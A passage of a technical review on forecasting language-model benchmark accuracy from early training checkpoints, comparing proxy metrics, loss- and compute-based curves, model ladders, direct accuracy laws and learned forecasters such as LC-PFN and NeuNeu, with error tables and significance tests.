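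The competing methods' near-perfect forecasts on these two benchmarks must be partly luck. OpenBookQA has 500 questions, so one question is worth 0.2 points, and an error below 0.05 points is less than a quarter of a question, which no method can achieve except by chance. But this doesn't reduce the proxy's errors, and its 6.9-point error on OpenBookQA equals 34 or 35 questions.

The errors can also vary widely between similar benchmarks. ARC Easy and ARC Challenge differ mainly in difficulty, yet the forecast from loss was most accurate on ARC Easy and least accurate on ARC Challenge, where it missed by 13.1 points. A method's error on one benchmark therefore doesn't show how it would do on a similar one, and the ARC Easy result doesn't establish that loss is the right predictor for easy science questions.

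### Proxies with fixed weights did better

In the table, the chosen proxy had fixed weights (uniform, frequency or inverse frequency) on five benchmarks and weights that changed during training (entropy, probability or expert-disagreement) on the other five. Patel's team does not discuss this pattern.

| Weights of the chosen proxy | Benchmarks | Proxy | Loss | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | HellaSwag, SocialIQA, WinoGrande, CommonsenseQA, MMLU | 0.007 | 0.048 | 0.067 |
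| Changing | BoolQ, ARC Challenge, ARC Easy, OpenBookQA, PIQA | 0.041 | 0.071 | 0.042 |

Every proxy with fixed weights had a smaller error than every proxy with changing weights. With five benchmarks in each group, a complete separation in either direction would occur by chance about once in 126 times. The proxy was no better than compute on the benchmarks where the weights changed, so its average advantage over compute comes entirely from the other five.

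A probability-weighted proxy's relation to accuracy in the first 80,000 steps might not hold a million steps later, because the proxy gives more and more weight to tokens that the model has recently learned to predict.

This is still a pattern found after the fact in ten data points, and the benchmarks themselves might explain it. BoolQ is noisy and OpenBookQA is small, so any proxy might have done badly on them. An easy way to test the idea is to repeat the selection with only the 30 proxies that have fixed weights and check whether the errors on the second group fall.

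### Why loss and compute might do worse

Patel's team thinks the result arises because compute and loss on web text don't depend on the task. FineWeb loss and the step number are the same whether the developer wants to forecast accuracy on science questions or pronoun resolution. A proxy is computed from solutions to the benchmark's own problems, so the team argues that its relation to accuracy is less likely to drift as training progresses.

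This argument is weaker within a single run than across different models. Within a run, the loss falls and the step number rises more or less steadily, so either one identifies the checkpoint, and the checkpoint determines the accuracy. With the right curve, the loss would therefore predict HellaSwag accuracy as well as a proxy would. The proxy can still be better, but only because its curve against accuracy has a simpler shape, which a few early points can determine.

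The experiment doesn't control for the shape of the fitted curve. It pairs the proxy with a power law, loss with an exponential and compute with a sigmoid, so the proxy's success could come from the proxy, the power law or both. An accelerating exponential might overshoot on HellaSwag even with a proxy as the predictor, and a formula that can level off might do much better with loss. Fitting all three formulas to all three predictors would separate the two effects, and would take nine fits per benchmark and no new training.

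Another reason to expect poor forecasts from compute is that almost all of the fall in learning rate came after step 80,000, and the step number does not reflect it. Loss and proxies do, because evaluators measure them on the model itself, but they can still give poor forecasts. For example, if the falling learning rate lowers the loss by more than the accuracy gain would suggest, a curve fitted at a high learning rate will overestimate accuracy from the final loss on many benchmarks at once.

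Schaeffer and colleagues showed that accuracy is also hard to predict because it depends on the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the right one. A model always answers correctly when the right option has more than half of the options' total probability, but a smaller share is a poor guide to whether it will. The probabilities of the right and wrong options tend to rise together as compute grows, but for a given probability of the right option, those of the wrong ones can vary by several orders of magnitude.

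Schaeffer's team argues that such fluctuations don't cancel out over a thousand questions. When probability moves from one wrong option to another, the score changes only if one of them is close to overtaking the right answer. The average probability on wrong options is therefore a poor predictor of accuracy, and a forecaster would have to predict the probability of each option on each question separately.

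This argument counts against compute and loss on web text, but also against the proxies, since expert solutions do not show how much probability the model gives to each wrong option. Patel's team cites the argument as a reason for including margin and wrong-confidence in its library. Those metrics compare the expert's token with the model's most probable token at each position, which may not belong to any wrong option. The inner split selected neither metric on any benchmark. It selected top-k accuracy nine times and reciprocal rank once. The successful forecasts used no information about the wrong options, which suggests that within one run the influence of those options changes slowly enough for a fitted curve to account for much of it.

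### How much ten benchmarks can establish

The proxy had a smaller error than loss on seven of the ten benchmarks, and a smaller error than compute on a different seven. If two methods were equally good, a split of 7–3 or wider in either direction would occur about 34% of the time, so by this sign test the results are quite compatible with no real difference.

The sign test ignores the sizes of the differences, and these favor the proxy. The proxy did worse than FineWeb loss by 0.4, 0.5 and 4.8 points in three cases, but better by as much as 10.9 points in others. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size, gives a probability of about 6% for a result this extreme against loss and 16% against compute. The evidence that the proxy predicts better is therefore moderately strong for the comparison with loss but weak for the comparison with compute.

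The median errors are in the same order as the means, at about 1.9 points for the proxy, 4.7 for compute and 5.7 for loss, so a single bad forecast does not explain the result. But the proxy's advantage over compute depends heavily on HellaSwag and CommonsenseQA, where the sigmoid missed by more than 10 points. Without those two benchmarks, the mean errors are 2.9 points for the proxy and 3.9 for compute, while the proxy's advantage over loss hardly changes.

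All of these calculations treat the ten benchmarks as independent trials, but they share one training run and one final checkpoint. The loss curves for all ten also use the same FineWeb loss at that checkpoint, so if this value is unusual, or if its relation to ability changes late in training, every loss forecast will be off. Because the errors are correlated, the true uncertainty is larger than the tests imply. Adding more benchmarks on the same run would help only a little, much less than a second run with a different architecture or learning rate schedule.

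Using several held-out checkpoints would also improve the test with little extra work. Patel's team could score the same fits at, for example, steps 200,000, 400,000 and 800,000 as well as at the end. The RMSE would then average errors from several checkpoints, and comparing those errors would show whether the rival methods get steadily less accurate as they predict further ahead or become inaccurate suddenly.

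### Errors compared with sampling error and checkpoint noise

Even a perfect forecasting method would miss the measured scores slightly, because a benchmark has a limited number of questions. Gu and colleagues specify how many questions OLMES uses for each benchmark, which for most of the larger sets is a random sample of 1,000. The standard error of a score p on n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n). The table gives this error for a score of 75%.

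| Benchmarks | Questions | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 500 | 1.9 |
| ARC Easy, BoolQ, HellaSwag, PIQA, SocialIQA | 1,000 | 1.4 |
| ARC Challenge, CommonsenseQA, WinoGrande | 1,172 to 1,267 | 1.2 to 1.3 |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.4 |

This yardstick needs care because every checkpoint answers the same questions. If the sample happens to be easy, the early scores are high too, and the fitted curve already reflects that. But the curve cannot predict chance variation in how much the score changes. If 15% of 1,000 questions go from wrong to right between two checkpoints and 5% go from right to wrong, the score rises by 10 points, and the standard error is again 1.4 points. The figures in the table are therefore about the right size.

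The proxy's error is more than twice the standard error on four benchmarks (BoolQ, ARC Easy, OpenBookQA and PIQA), compared with six for loss and seven for compute. On the six benchmarks where the proxy's error is within two standard errors, its forecasts are about as accurate as the size of the benchmark allows anyone to verify. Differences such as 1.6 against 1.1 points on SocialIQA, or 2.9 against 2.5 on PIQA, are too small to show which method was better.

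Checkpoint noise sets another limit. *Signal and Noise* conjectures that forecasting error can be smaller than the fluctuation in the target model's score only by chance. Over the last 30 checkpoints of an earlier 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, this fluctuation was about 0.3% of the score on HellaSwag, or roughly 0.2 points at an accuracy of 80%. The proxy's error of 0.3 points is close to that limit.

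On two other benchmarks, the proxy's error seems to have been smaller than the noise between checkpoints. In a group of smaller models, Heineman's team found fluctuations of about 0.4% of the score on MMLU and 1% on CommonsenseQA. If OLMo-3-7B is similar, its scores fluctuate by about 0.2 points on MMLU and 0.8 on CommonsenseQA, while the proxy missed by 0.1 and 0.4. Those forecasts were very good, but repeating the test at a neighbouring checkpoint would probably give somewhat larger errors. This noise is far too small to explain the rival methods' 10-point errors.

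### A search over 80 proxies and a missing rival

For each benchmark, the proxy method used the inner split to choose from 80 proxies, while loss and compute had one version each. This search is a legitimate part of the method, as in the 3.7-fold test, but it makes it harder to tell why the method predicted more accurately. A forecaster could run a similar search over losses on different texts, such as encyclopaedia articles, school books and code, and keep the loss that best predicts the later part of the window.

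The search probably doesn't explain all of the proxy's advantage. Choosing the better of the two rivals on each benchmark after seeing the results would have given a mean error of 3.1 points, still worse than the 2.4 points the proxy procedure achieved without such hindsight. However, choosing between two options gives much less opportunity to reduce the error than choosing among 80.

It is also unclear how much the search contributes. The chosen weightings may vary only because several proxies are almost equally good and noise determines which one is selected, though Patel's team takes the variety as evidence that broad coverage needs the whole library. If inverse-frequency weights are close to uniform, four of the ten choices are nearly plain top-k accuracy with different values of k. Here too, the errors of one fixed proxy on all the benchmarks would show how much the search helps.

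The most important missing comparison is with a task-specific loss. Top-k accuracy on expert solutions and loss on web text differ in both the text and the statistic, so comparing them can't show which difference matters. Comparing web-text loss with ordinary cross-entropy on the expert solutions would isolate the effect of the text. Patel and colleagues include this cross-entropy in their library of 80, but neither it nor any of its weighted versions was ever selected on the inner split, and they do not report its forecasts. In Koh's experiments with a smaller and a larger model, this kind of loss was nearly as good as the more elaborate rBridge score.

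The loss on the benchmark's correct answers is another possible predictor, and *Signal and Noise* gives an idea of how well it might work. Heineman's team predicted the accuracy of a 13-billion-parameter model from models with about 1 billion parameters or fewer, first predicting this loss from compute and then accuracy from the loss. The table compares the errors on the six benchmarks for which both studies give figures.

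| Benchmark | Task-specific loss, across models (% of true score) | Proxy, along one run (points) | FineWeb loss, along one run (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 1.4 | 0.3 | 9.4 |
| ARC Easy | 5.3 | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| ARC Challenge | 9.7 | 2.2 | 13.1 |
| MMLU | 4.3 | 0.1 | 3.6 |
| SocialIQA | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| PIQA | 0.5 | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| Mean | 3.6 | 2.0 | 5.0 |

At a typical accuracy of 75%, a relative error of 3.6% is 2.7 points, much closer to the proxy's average error than to that of FineWeb loss. The two studies used different models and different kinds of extrapolation, so this comparison does not show which predictor is better. But it suggests that the proxy's lead over loss would be much smaller if the loss were computed on the right text.

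## Combining the two fits into one forecast

At step 80,000, a developer has to extrapolate the proxy to step 1.4 million and then convert it into an accuracy. Patel and colleagues tested the extrapolation and the conversion separately, on different benchmarks. Their 18-fold test of accuracy probably used the proxy value measured at the end of training. If so, its average error of 2.4 percentage points doesn't include any error from forecasting the proxy.

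### Measured and forecast inputs

Patel's team does not state which proxy value it put into the curve, but the description of the experiment suggests it used the one measured at step 1.4 million. The team does not mention extrapolating a proxy or a loss to that step, and it gives no formula for how FineWeb loss changes over time. For WinoGrande and ARC Challenge, it plotted accuracy against each predictor and marked the held-out checkpoint with a star. Placing the star on the proxy plots requires a proxy value for step 1.4 million, and the measured value is the natural choice.

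On this reading, the three methods had different information.

| Predictor | Value used for step 1.4 million | Available at step 80,000? | Mean error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | the step number | yes | 5.5 |
| FineWeb loss | measured on the final checkpoint | no | 5.9 |
| Proxy | measured on the final checkpoint | no | 2.4 |

Only the compute method made its forecast from early data alone. The proxy and loss methods both used a late measurement, so the comparison between them is still fair, but some of the proxy's lead over compute may come from that measurement.

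The test does show that a relation between proxy and accuracy, fitted to the first 6% of the run, still held to within 2.4 points on average at the end. Any forecast from a proxy needs such a stable relation. FineWeb loss lacked one, at least with the exponential formula. Its curve missed by 5.9 points even with the true final loss, so forecasting the loss better would not have solved the problem.

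Testing the combined forecast would require no new training. Patel's team could fit a power law over time to each chosen proxy up to step 80,000, extend it to step 1.4 million and put that value into the accuracy curve. Reporting the proxy's error, the curve's error and the total error for each benchmark would show where the forecasts go wrong. The loss method would need the same test.

### How the two errors combine

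Let g be the fitted accuracy curve, Φ the true proxy value at the target step, Φ̂ its forecast and A the true accuracy. Adding and subtracting g(Φ) splits the error of the full forecast into two parts:

g(Φ̂) − A = [g(Φ̂) − g(Φ)] + [g(Φ) − A].

The bracket on the right is the curve's own error, which the 18-fold test measured. The other bracket is the effect of a wrong proxy value. If the proxy error is small, this effect is about the slope of the curve times the proxy error, so

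accuracy error ≈ g′(Φ) · (Φ̂ − Φ) + curve error.

Suppose a proxy rises from 0.40 to 0.70 during training while accuracy rises from 45% to 80%. The average slope is 0.35/0.30, or about 1.17. The proxy forecasts in the 3.7-fold test had a mean NMAE of 0.03, which is an error of 0.009 on the proxy's range of 0.30. Multiplying that error by the slope gives 0.0105, or about one percentage point of accuracy. The proxy's range cancels out, so multiplying the rise in accuracy by the NMAE gives the same answer (0.35 × 0.03 = 0.0105).

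The total error is 3.5 points if the two errors have the same sign and 1.4 points if they have opposite signs. If they are independent, the typical total is roughly the square root of the sum of their squares, or 2.6 points. The table shows the same calculation for larger proxy errors.

| NMAE of the proxy forecast | Effect on accuracy | Total, if independent | Total, if in the same direction |
|---|---|---|---|
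| 0.03 | 1.1 | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| 0.09 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 5.6 |
| 0.15 | 5.3 | 5.8 | 7.7 |

Forecasting from compute had an average error of 5.5 points. The proxy method would therefore no longer be more accurate at an NMAE of about 0.09 if the errors always had the same sign, or about 0.14 if they were independent. Even the lower threshold is three times the error in the 3.7-fold test.

The average slope may also overstate how much a proxy error changes the accuracy forecast. With Patel's formula, g(Φ) = a − bΦ^(−c), the slope is bcΦ^(−c−1), which falls as the proxy rises. In the example, if c is 1, the slope at the end of training is 0.67, and a proxy error of 0.009 changes the forecast by 0.6 points instead of one. By contrast, the exponential curve in loss gets steeper as the loss falls. In the earlier example with a floor of 25%, an error of 0.01 in the loss changes the forecast by 0.5 points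 when accuracy is 60%, and by 0.9 when it is 81%.

### Why an NMAE of 0.03 is probably optimistic

The figure of 0.03 comes from a window that ended at step 350,000 and a target at step 1.3 million. A forecast from step 80,000 has less than a quarter of that window and, relative to the window's length, a horizon almost five times as long. The two example curves with ceilings of 0.80 and 0.715 nearly coincide up to step 80,000, but their gap at step 1.4 million is 15% of the higher curve's rise since step 10,000. If accuracy rose by 0.35 over the same stretch, picking the wrong curve would shift the accuracy forecast by 5.3 points. The curves are invented, so this is a possible error rather than an estimate of the usual one, but it would be enough to erase the proxy's advantage.

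The two tests also used different benchmarks, with reasoning problems in the 3.7-fold test and OLMES's multiple-choice questions in the accuracy test. A proxy should be less noisy on OLMES, which has hundreds or thousands of questions per benchmark, compared with AIME's 30. But solutions to OLMES's easier questions are probably shorter and contain fewer informative tokens, which could make the proxy worse.

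A full forecast also needs a single proxy that both follows a power law over time and keeps a stable relation with accuracy, and a proxy that does one well may do the other badly. A forecaster could use the inner split to choose a proxy by fitting both curves to the earlier half of the window, forecasting accuracy in the later half, and keeping the proxy with the smallest accuracy error. Because this selection would use benchmark scores, it would work only where early scores are informative.

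The two errors also may not be independent, because the learning rate had hardly fallen by step 80,000 and its later fall may affect both fits. If that fall raises the proxy above its extrapolated value, and raises accuracy by even more than the proxy's rise would suggest, then the proxy forecast and the accuracy curve are both too low and the errors add. If accuracy instead rises by less than the proxy's rise would suggest, the errors partly cancel.

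### Benchmarks without usable early scores

The accuracy curve has three parameters, so fitting it requires at least three early scores that differ by more than noise, and preferably many more. OLMES provides such scores, but hard reasoning benchmarks usually do not. Patel's team averages each score over five attempts, so AIME's 30 problems yield 150 answers. A checkpoint that succeeds on 1% of attempts would get one or two right, with a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points, so a forecaster could hardly tell it from one that succeeds on 2%.

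This is awkward because Patel and colleagues say that forecasts are most valuable for such benchmarks. They acknowledge that they have not shown accuracy forecasts on them.

More attempts per problem could make some early scores usable. Programmers often report pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k attempts. A problem with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 27.5% chance of at least one success in 32 independent attempts. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple, in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, modelled this pass rate Q on HumanEval as

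log(−log Q) = log A + α log C + β log k + δ log C log k,

where C is training compute and A, α, β and δ are fitted. The last term lets extra attempts help more as compute grows. They fitted the formula to smaller models with up to 32 attempts, and its average error on the remaining data was 2.8 points. Generating 32 answers per problem at every checkpoint is expensive, though, and gives up much of the speed that makes proxy metrics attractive. It also helps only if the model sometimes succeeds.

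A forecaster could instead borrow the accuracy curve from another model. In Koh's experiments with rBridge, a borrowed curve transferred well on some benchmarks but missed by almost 10 points on another.

### Model ladders

Researchers who extrapolate across models have more experience with chained forecasts. In 2024 Bhagia and others introduced the model ladder, a series of small models trained to the end for the purpose of predicting a large one. The ladder method predicts the loss on a benchmark's correct answers from the number of parameters and training tokens, and then predicts accuracy from that loss. The usual formula for the loss is the one Hoffmann's team popularised, and a common formula for accuracy is the logistic curve

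accuracy = b + a / (1 + exp(−k(L − L₀))).

This is the compute method's sigmoid with the loss L in place of the logarithm of the step number. The floor is b, the ceiling is a + b, and the midpoint is L₀. The slope parameter k is negative so that accuracy rises as the loss falls.

One ladder, trained with 1% of the combined compute of its two targets, predicted the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 4 trillion tokens and a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 5 trillion. The forecasts were within 2 points on four of eight OLMES tasks. On the other four, where scores varied relatively strongly between neighbouring checkpoints, the average error was 6.9 points. The average error over all eight tasks was therefore between 3.5 and 4.5 points. This includes the error in the predicted loss, so it is a more realistic guide to the error of a complete forecast with the proxy method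 than that method's own 2.4 points.

The intermediate loss helps diagnose forecast errors. Once the large model is trained, a developer can compare its measured loss with the predicted loss, then put the measured loss into the accuracy curve to see how much error remains. The equation for the proxy method splits the error in the same way.

This kind of ladder suits multiple-choice questions, where the model ranks a list of options. Krajewski's team notes that it is not obvious which loss to use for tasks where the model writes code or a free-form answer. A proxy computed on expert solutions could be used for these tasks because it needs no list of options, but no one has yet shown that it works in a ladder.

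### The direct accuracy law

Krajewski's team proposes leaving out the intermediate quantity and fitting accuracy to compute. For models with a fixed ratio of training tokens to parameters, its law is

−log Q = A/C^α,

where Q is accuracy, C is compute, and A and α are positive numbers fitted for each benchmark. On multiple-choice benchmarks, Q must first be corrected for guessing:

Q′ = (Q − Q_random) / (1 − Q_random).

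A score of 25% on four-option questions becomes 0, and a score of 62.5% becomes 0.5. The team estimates Q_random from ten very small models instead of assuming the theoretical chance level.

The formula gives an S-shaped curve with only two parameters. If α is 0.25, multiplying compute by 16 halves −log Q, which is the same as taking the square root of Q. Starting from 6.25%, successive 16-fold increases raise Q to 25%, 50%, 70.7% and 84.1%. The gains grow at first and then shrink, as they often do on real benchmarks. The law needs only two parameters because it assumes a ceiling of 100%. The team offers a version with a lower ceiling for benchmarks that contain mislabelled or ambiguous questions.

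The team trained models with up to 17 billion parameters, mostly on web text with some code and mathematics. It fitted the law to runs that used between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 6 × 10²¹ operations, then predicted the accuracy of runs up to 6.7 times larger. It excluded from the fits any run that scored less than 5 points above chance, because such scores were too noisy. The error averaged 2.0 points over 12 benchmarks and was below 3 on all of them except GSM8K, where it was 5.6. A more flexible curve with six parameters did better on half of the benchmarks, but its average error was higher, at 2.5 points.

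In a separate comparison, the direct law beat both of the two-stage versions that the team tried.

| Method | Mean error on larger runs, in points | R² on the fitted runs |
|---|---|---|
| Direct power law | 1.5 | 0.986 |
| Direct law with six parameters | 2.0 | 0.993 |
| Compute to loss, then a straight line to accuracy | 4.4 | 0.943 |
| Compute to loss, then a logistic curve to accuracy | 4.7 | 0.974 |

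Krajewski's team attributes the difference to compounding errors, in which mistakes in the predicted loss grow when the accuracy curve converts loss to accuracy. That is plausible, but these totals don't show how much each stage contributed. The team also writes that the two-stage methods often matched the fitted runs better than the direct methods did. The averages in the table show the reverse, so some of the two-stage error may come from accuracy curves that already fitted those runs less well. Putting the large models' measured loss into the accuracy curve would show how much of the error comes from each stage.

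The team's other findings are a reason for caution in judging any predictor by its fit. Almost every loss the team tried, including losses on ordinary web text, explained more than 95% of the variation in accuracy across its models. FineWeb loss explained 99% on ARC Challenge. On the OLMo-3-7B run, a curve based on FineWeb loss mispredicted accuracy on the same benchmark by 13.1 points, although the model and formula differed from those behind the 99% figure.

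*Scaling Laws for Predicting Downstream Performance in LLMs*, by Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), reports the opposite ranking, with chained fits doing much better than a direct fit to compute. Its two-stage method predicts pretraining loss from compute and then benchmark performance from loss, using only models that have begun to improve on the benchmark. Fitted to models with up to 3 billion parameters, it predicted the performance of models with 7 and 13 billion parameters with error margins of 5% and 10%.

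### When to chain and when to fit accuracy directly

The two studies might disagree partly because they differ in how many small models score near chance. These models add almost no information to a direct fit, and Krajewski's team discards them. In a two-stage fit, they still help establish how loss falls with compute, since loss improves long before accuracy does. A two-stage fit should therefore do better when only the few largest models score above chance. When most models score well above chance, as on the easier OLMES benchmarks, a direct fit has enough data and avoids one source of error.

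Chaining also makes it easier to account for different training data. *Scaling Laws for Predicting Downstream Performance in LLMs* extends its method to mixtures of general text and code by predicting a separate loss for each domain. A law that predicts accuracy from compute alone has no term for the mixture, so a developer would have to fit it again for each one. When Krajewski's team trained models on C4, a collection of web pages, the models' scores on code and mathematics stayed near chance however much compute the team used.

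Within one training run, the two-parameter law does not strictly apply, because the ratio of tokens to parameters keeps rising. Krajewski's team has a second formula for varying ratios, with N parameters and D training tokens:

−log Q = A/N^α + B/D^β.

It had an average error of 1.8 points on held-out runs, which included the largest runs and those with the most tokens per parameter (160). OLMo-3-7B ends at about 850 tokens per parameter, far outside the tested range. All of these fits also used the final checkpoints of separate runs, whereas an early checkpoint of one long run is taken while the learning rate is still high.

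N does not change during a run, so A/N^α is a constant, and it sets a ceiling on accuracy that the early checkpoints barely constrain. For example, the invented benchmark scored 50% at step 10,000 and 65% at step 80,000, with a chance level of 25%. After the correction for guessing, the direct law with no constant predicts 81.0% at step 1.4 million. With a constant of 0.2 (a ceiling of 86.4%), it fits the two early scores just as well but predicts 77.6%. Fitting accuracy directly removes the need for a proxy, but the ceiling is still hard to estimate.

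The chained method is closer to a direct fit than it looks. If the proxy follows f(t) = a − b t^(−c) and is already close to its ceiling a, then

g(f(t)) ≈ g(a) − g′(a) · b · t^(−c).

The combined forecast is a power law for accuracy in training steps. Its exponent c comes from the proxy, whereas a direct fit would estimate c from the accuracies. The proxy is therefore worth the extra step when it gives a more precise estimate of c than the accuracies do. This is most likely on small or noisy benchmarks, provided they still have enough early scores to fit g. On MMLU, whose scores are unusually precise, a direct fit may do just as well.

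A developer can run both methods on the same checkpoints with little extra compute. If one predicts 72% and the other 80%, the early data do not determine the final score well. A range of plausible scores would then be more useful than either number, and the developer can try to estimate one with a forecasting model trained on past runs. Agreement between the two methods is less informative, because both extrapolate from the same high-learning-rate checkpoints and could miss the same late improvement.

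## Forecasters learned from past training runs

Every forecast described so far fits a curve, whose formula is chosen in advance, to early checkpoints. When the fitting window is short, the choice of formula can determine the forecast, as it did on HellaSwag. A forecaster can instead learn from completed runs how accuracy usually continues and how uncertain that continuation is.

### Tasks that fit no simple curve

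The case against relying on one formula comes largely from a 2025 re-analysis by Lourie and colleagues. They examined the results of Gadre's team on 46 tasks and counted a task as predictable if its scores lay close to that team's exponential curve relating scores to loss. Only 18 tasks (39%) met this criterion. The paper gives no numerical cut-off for a close fit, so another reader might classify a few tasks differently.

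The other 28 tasks had one of five irregular shapes. A proxy metric could help with some of them.

| Shape | Score as the loss falls | What a proxy could change |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse | gets worse | nothing, if the proxy keeps rising |
| Nonmonotonic | changes direction | nothing, if the proxy keeps rising |
| Noisy | improves, with wide scatter | progress is easier to see, but the score is as noisy as before |
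| Trendless | shows no pattern | helps only if the loss was the wrong predictor |
| Breakthrough | stays low, then climbs steeply | early progress becomes visible, but not the start of the climb |

Patel's accuracy curve, a − bΦ^(−c), can only rise with the proxy. If a model gets better at continuing expert solutions but also becomes more likely to give a popular wrong answer, the curve will predict that accuracy rises when it actually falls.

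Lourie's team also found that the text used to measure loss can change the conclusion, and a proxy has a better chance of fixing this problem. On HellaSwag, models trained on two web corpora, C4 and RedPajama, followed the same curve when the team measured loss on C4. When it measured loss on computer code instead, the C4 models looked much better, even at a worse loss. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions, the same switch reversed which corpus looked better. A proxy computed on solutions to the benchmark's own problems removes the arbitrary choice of text, although the forecaster still has to choose an expert.

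The 39% figure depends partly on the models and prompts used. Lourie's team compared results on ten of the tasks with those of Magnusson's team, who had used different architectures and prompts. CommonsenseQA changed direction in Gadre's data but followed a clean curve in Magnusson's. BoolQ showed a trend in Gadre's data but none in Magnusson's, because Magnusson's models covered too narrow a range of losses. All of these trends are across different models, so trends within a single training run might be more regular. Patel's ten benchmarks come from the evaluation standard that Magnusson's team used, and good forecasts on them are little evidence about tasks with irregular trends.

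### Formulas with a bend

One response is to use a more flexible formula. Caballero and others proposed one in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022). With one bend, it is

y = a + b x^(−c₀) · (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f),

where y is an error rate or a loss and x is a measure of scale such as compute. Well below x = d, the curve is a power law with exponent c₀. Well above it, the exponent is c₀ + c₁, and f sets how gradual the change is. If c₀ is 0.05 and c₁ is 0.5, each doubling of x removes about 3% of the error above the floor a before the bend and 32% after it, which resembles a breakthrough. If c₀ is 0.1 and c₁ is −0.3, the error falls at first and then grows by about 15% per doubling.

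The formula can therefore describe most of the irregular shapes, and Caballero's team reports that it extrapolates considerably more accurately than simpler forms. But it has six parameters instead of three, and each additional bend needs three more. If the bend comes after the fitting window, the early checkpoints contain no information about d, f or c₁, so the formula can't predict a breakthrough there even if it can describe it afterwards.

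*Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) points out that many scaling curves start almost flat before following a power law. In double descent, the error falls, rises and falls again. A forecaster who has seen many such curves could at least allow for these possibilities.

### Learning from artificial curves

Researchers were extrapolating learning curves long before language models. Cortes and others estimated the final performance of classifiers from partial curves in 1993. Later work used such forecasts to stop unpromising runs. In 2014, Swersky and others built a probabilistic model of many partly finished runs to decide which to continue and when to start a new one. In 2015, Domhan and others combined 11 families of curves to estimate the probability that a run would beat the best result so far, and stopped the run if this probability fell to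 5% or less.

Domhan's method is Bayesian. It starts with a prior, a probability distribution over possible curves, and gives more weight to curves that match the observed points. The remaining uncertainty about the curve produces a range of forecasts. This is a systematic version of the advice to report every curve that fits almost equally well. The method is slow because it has to sample thousands of candidate curves for each forecast.

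In *Efficient Bayesian Learning Curve Extrapolation using Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, Adriaensen, Müller and colleagues (2023) replaced the sampling with a neural network called LC-PFN. They generated 10 million artificial curves by adding noise to weighted sums of curves from three families. One family is the same power law that Patel's team fits to its proxies, and the other two approach their ceilings at different rates. They trained the network to take each curve up to a random point and predict a probability distribution for later values. Given a real partial curve, the network produces this distribution in one forward pass, which takes less than a tenth of a second, compared with more than 100 seconds for the best version of the sampling method.

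Adriaensen's team then used LC-PFN with Domhan's stopping rule on real training runs. On 45 of 53 tasks, the combination found good models two to six times as fast as training every run to the end. It failed completely on three image-recognition tasks, probably because the real curves had an inflection point and none of the artificial ones did. The prior also excludes any curve that ends lower than it began, so it cannot represent inverse scaling. LC-PFN's forecasts therefore still depend on the shapes its designers chose, as they would with curve fitting.

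### NeuNeu, a network trained on real runs

Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a forecasting network, NeuNeu, on accuracy curves from real training runs. NeuNeu takes two inputs from the run it is forecasting: the accuracies measured so far on one task, with the compute used between measurements, and the probability that the latest checkpoint assigned to each of 256,000 tokens of web text. It then forecasts the accuracy after a further amount of compute that the user specifies.

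Four convolutional layers compress the token probabilities into a short list of numbers. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, combines this list with the accuracies and predicts the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles of the future accuracy. The 50th is the point forecast. The whole network has 19.5 million parameters and runs on a laptop in a few seconds.

The forecaster learns to predict quantiles by minimizing the pinball loss during training. For a quantile τ with predicted value q and true accuracy y, the loss is τ(y − q) if y is at least q, and (1 − τ)(q − y) otherwise. If the predicted 90th percentile is 3 points below the true accuracy, the loss is 2.7, but if it is 3 points above, the loss is only 0.3. The average loss is smallest when 90% of outcomes fall below the prediction.

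Hu's team trained NeuNeu on 144 public runs from the *DataDecide* collection of Magnusson's team, which covers six model sizes from 90 million to 1 billion parameters and 24 training corpora. Each run had accuracy curves for 66 tasks, giving 9,504 curves in total. During training, Hu's team randomly deleted 40% of the measurements so the network had to work with incomplete curves. Training took about two hours on a GPU.

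NeuNeu was tested on 18 other runs. Six used a corpus from NeuNeu's training data with a new random seed, six used a corpus missing from that data, five trained Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, and one trained OLMo-Hybrid-7B, which combines a transformer with a different type of network. NeuNeu used the first 20% of each run to predict accuracy at every later checkpoint. Its mean absolute error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a logistic curve that converts average loss into accuracy.

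Hu's team gave the logistic curve the true loss at each future checkpoint, so none of its error comes from forecasting the loss. However, the team fitted the curve to other runs and used no accuracies from the run it was predicting, while NeuNeu received a fifth of that run's accuracies. The two methods therefore differed in both their formulas and the information they had. Patel's team fitted its loss and proxy curves to early accuracies from the run being predicted, so NeuNeu's lead over this logistic curve does not show that it would beat those curves.

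On the unfamiliar models, Pythia and OLMo-Hybrid-7B, the logistic curve and the formula with a bend had about four times the error they had on familiar corpora. LC-PFN, which had no language-model data but saw the run's own early accuracies, got only moderately worse. The difference in information probably explains part of this result, since a fixed relation between loss and accuracy can be wrong from the start for a new architecture.

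### What the 66 tasks consist of

The 66 tasks are the 57 MMLU subjects and the nine other OLMES benchmarks, so MMLU makes up 86% of the average. The table gives the mean absolute error in percentage points, with the MMLU subjects averaged into one row.

| Benchmark | Always the training average | Logistic, true future loss | Broken law, true future loss | LC-PFN | NeuNeu, accuracies only | NeuNeu |
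|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | 5.3 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| ARC Easy | 7.9 | 5.0 | 6.5 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| BoolQ | 7.0 | 6.5 | 5.2 | 6.4 | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 8.8 | 4.7 | 5.2 | 4.5 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| HellaSwag | 6.6 | 4.0 | 2.9 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| MMLU | 3.9 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| OpenBookQA | 5.5 | 2.8 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| PIQA | 4.6 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
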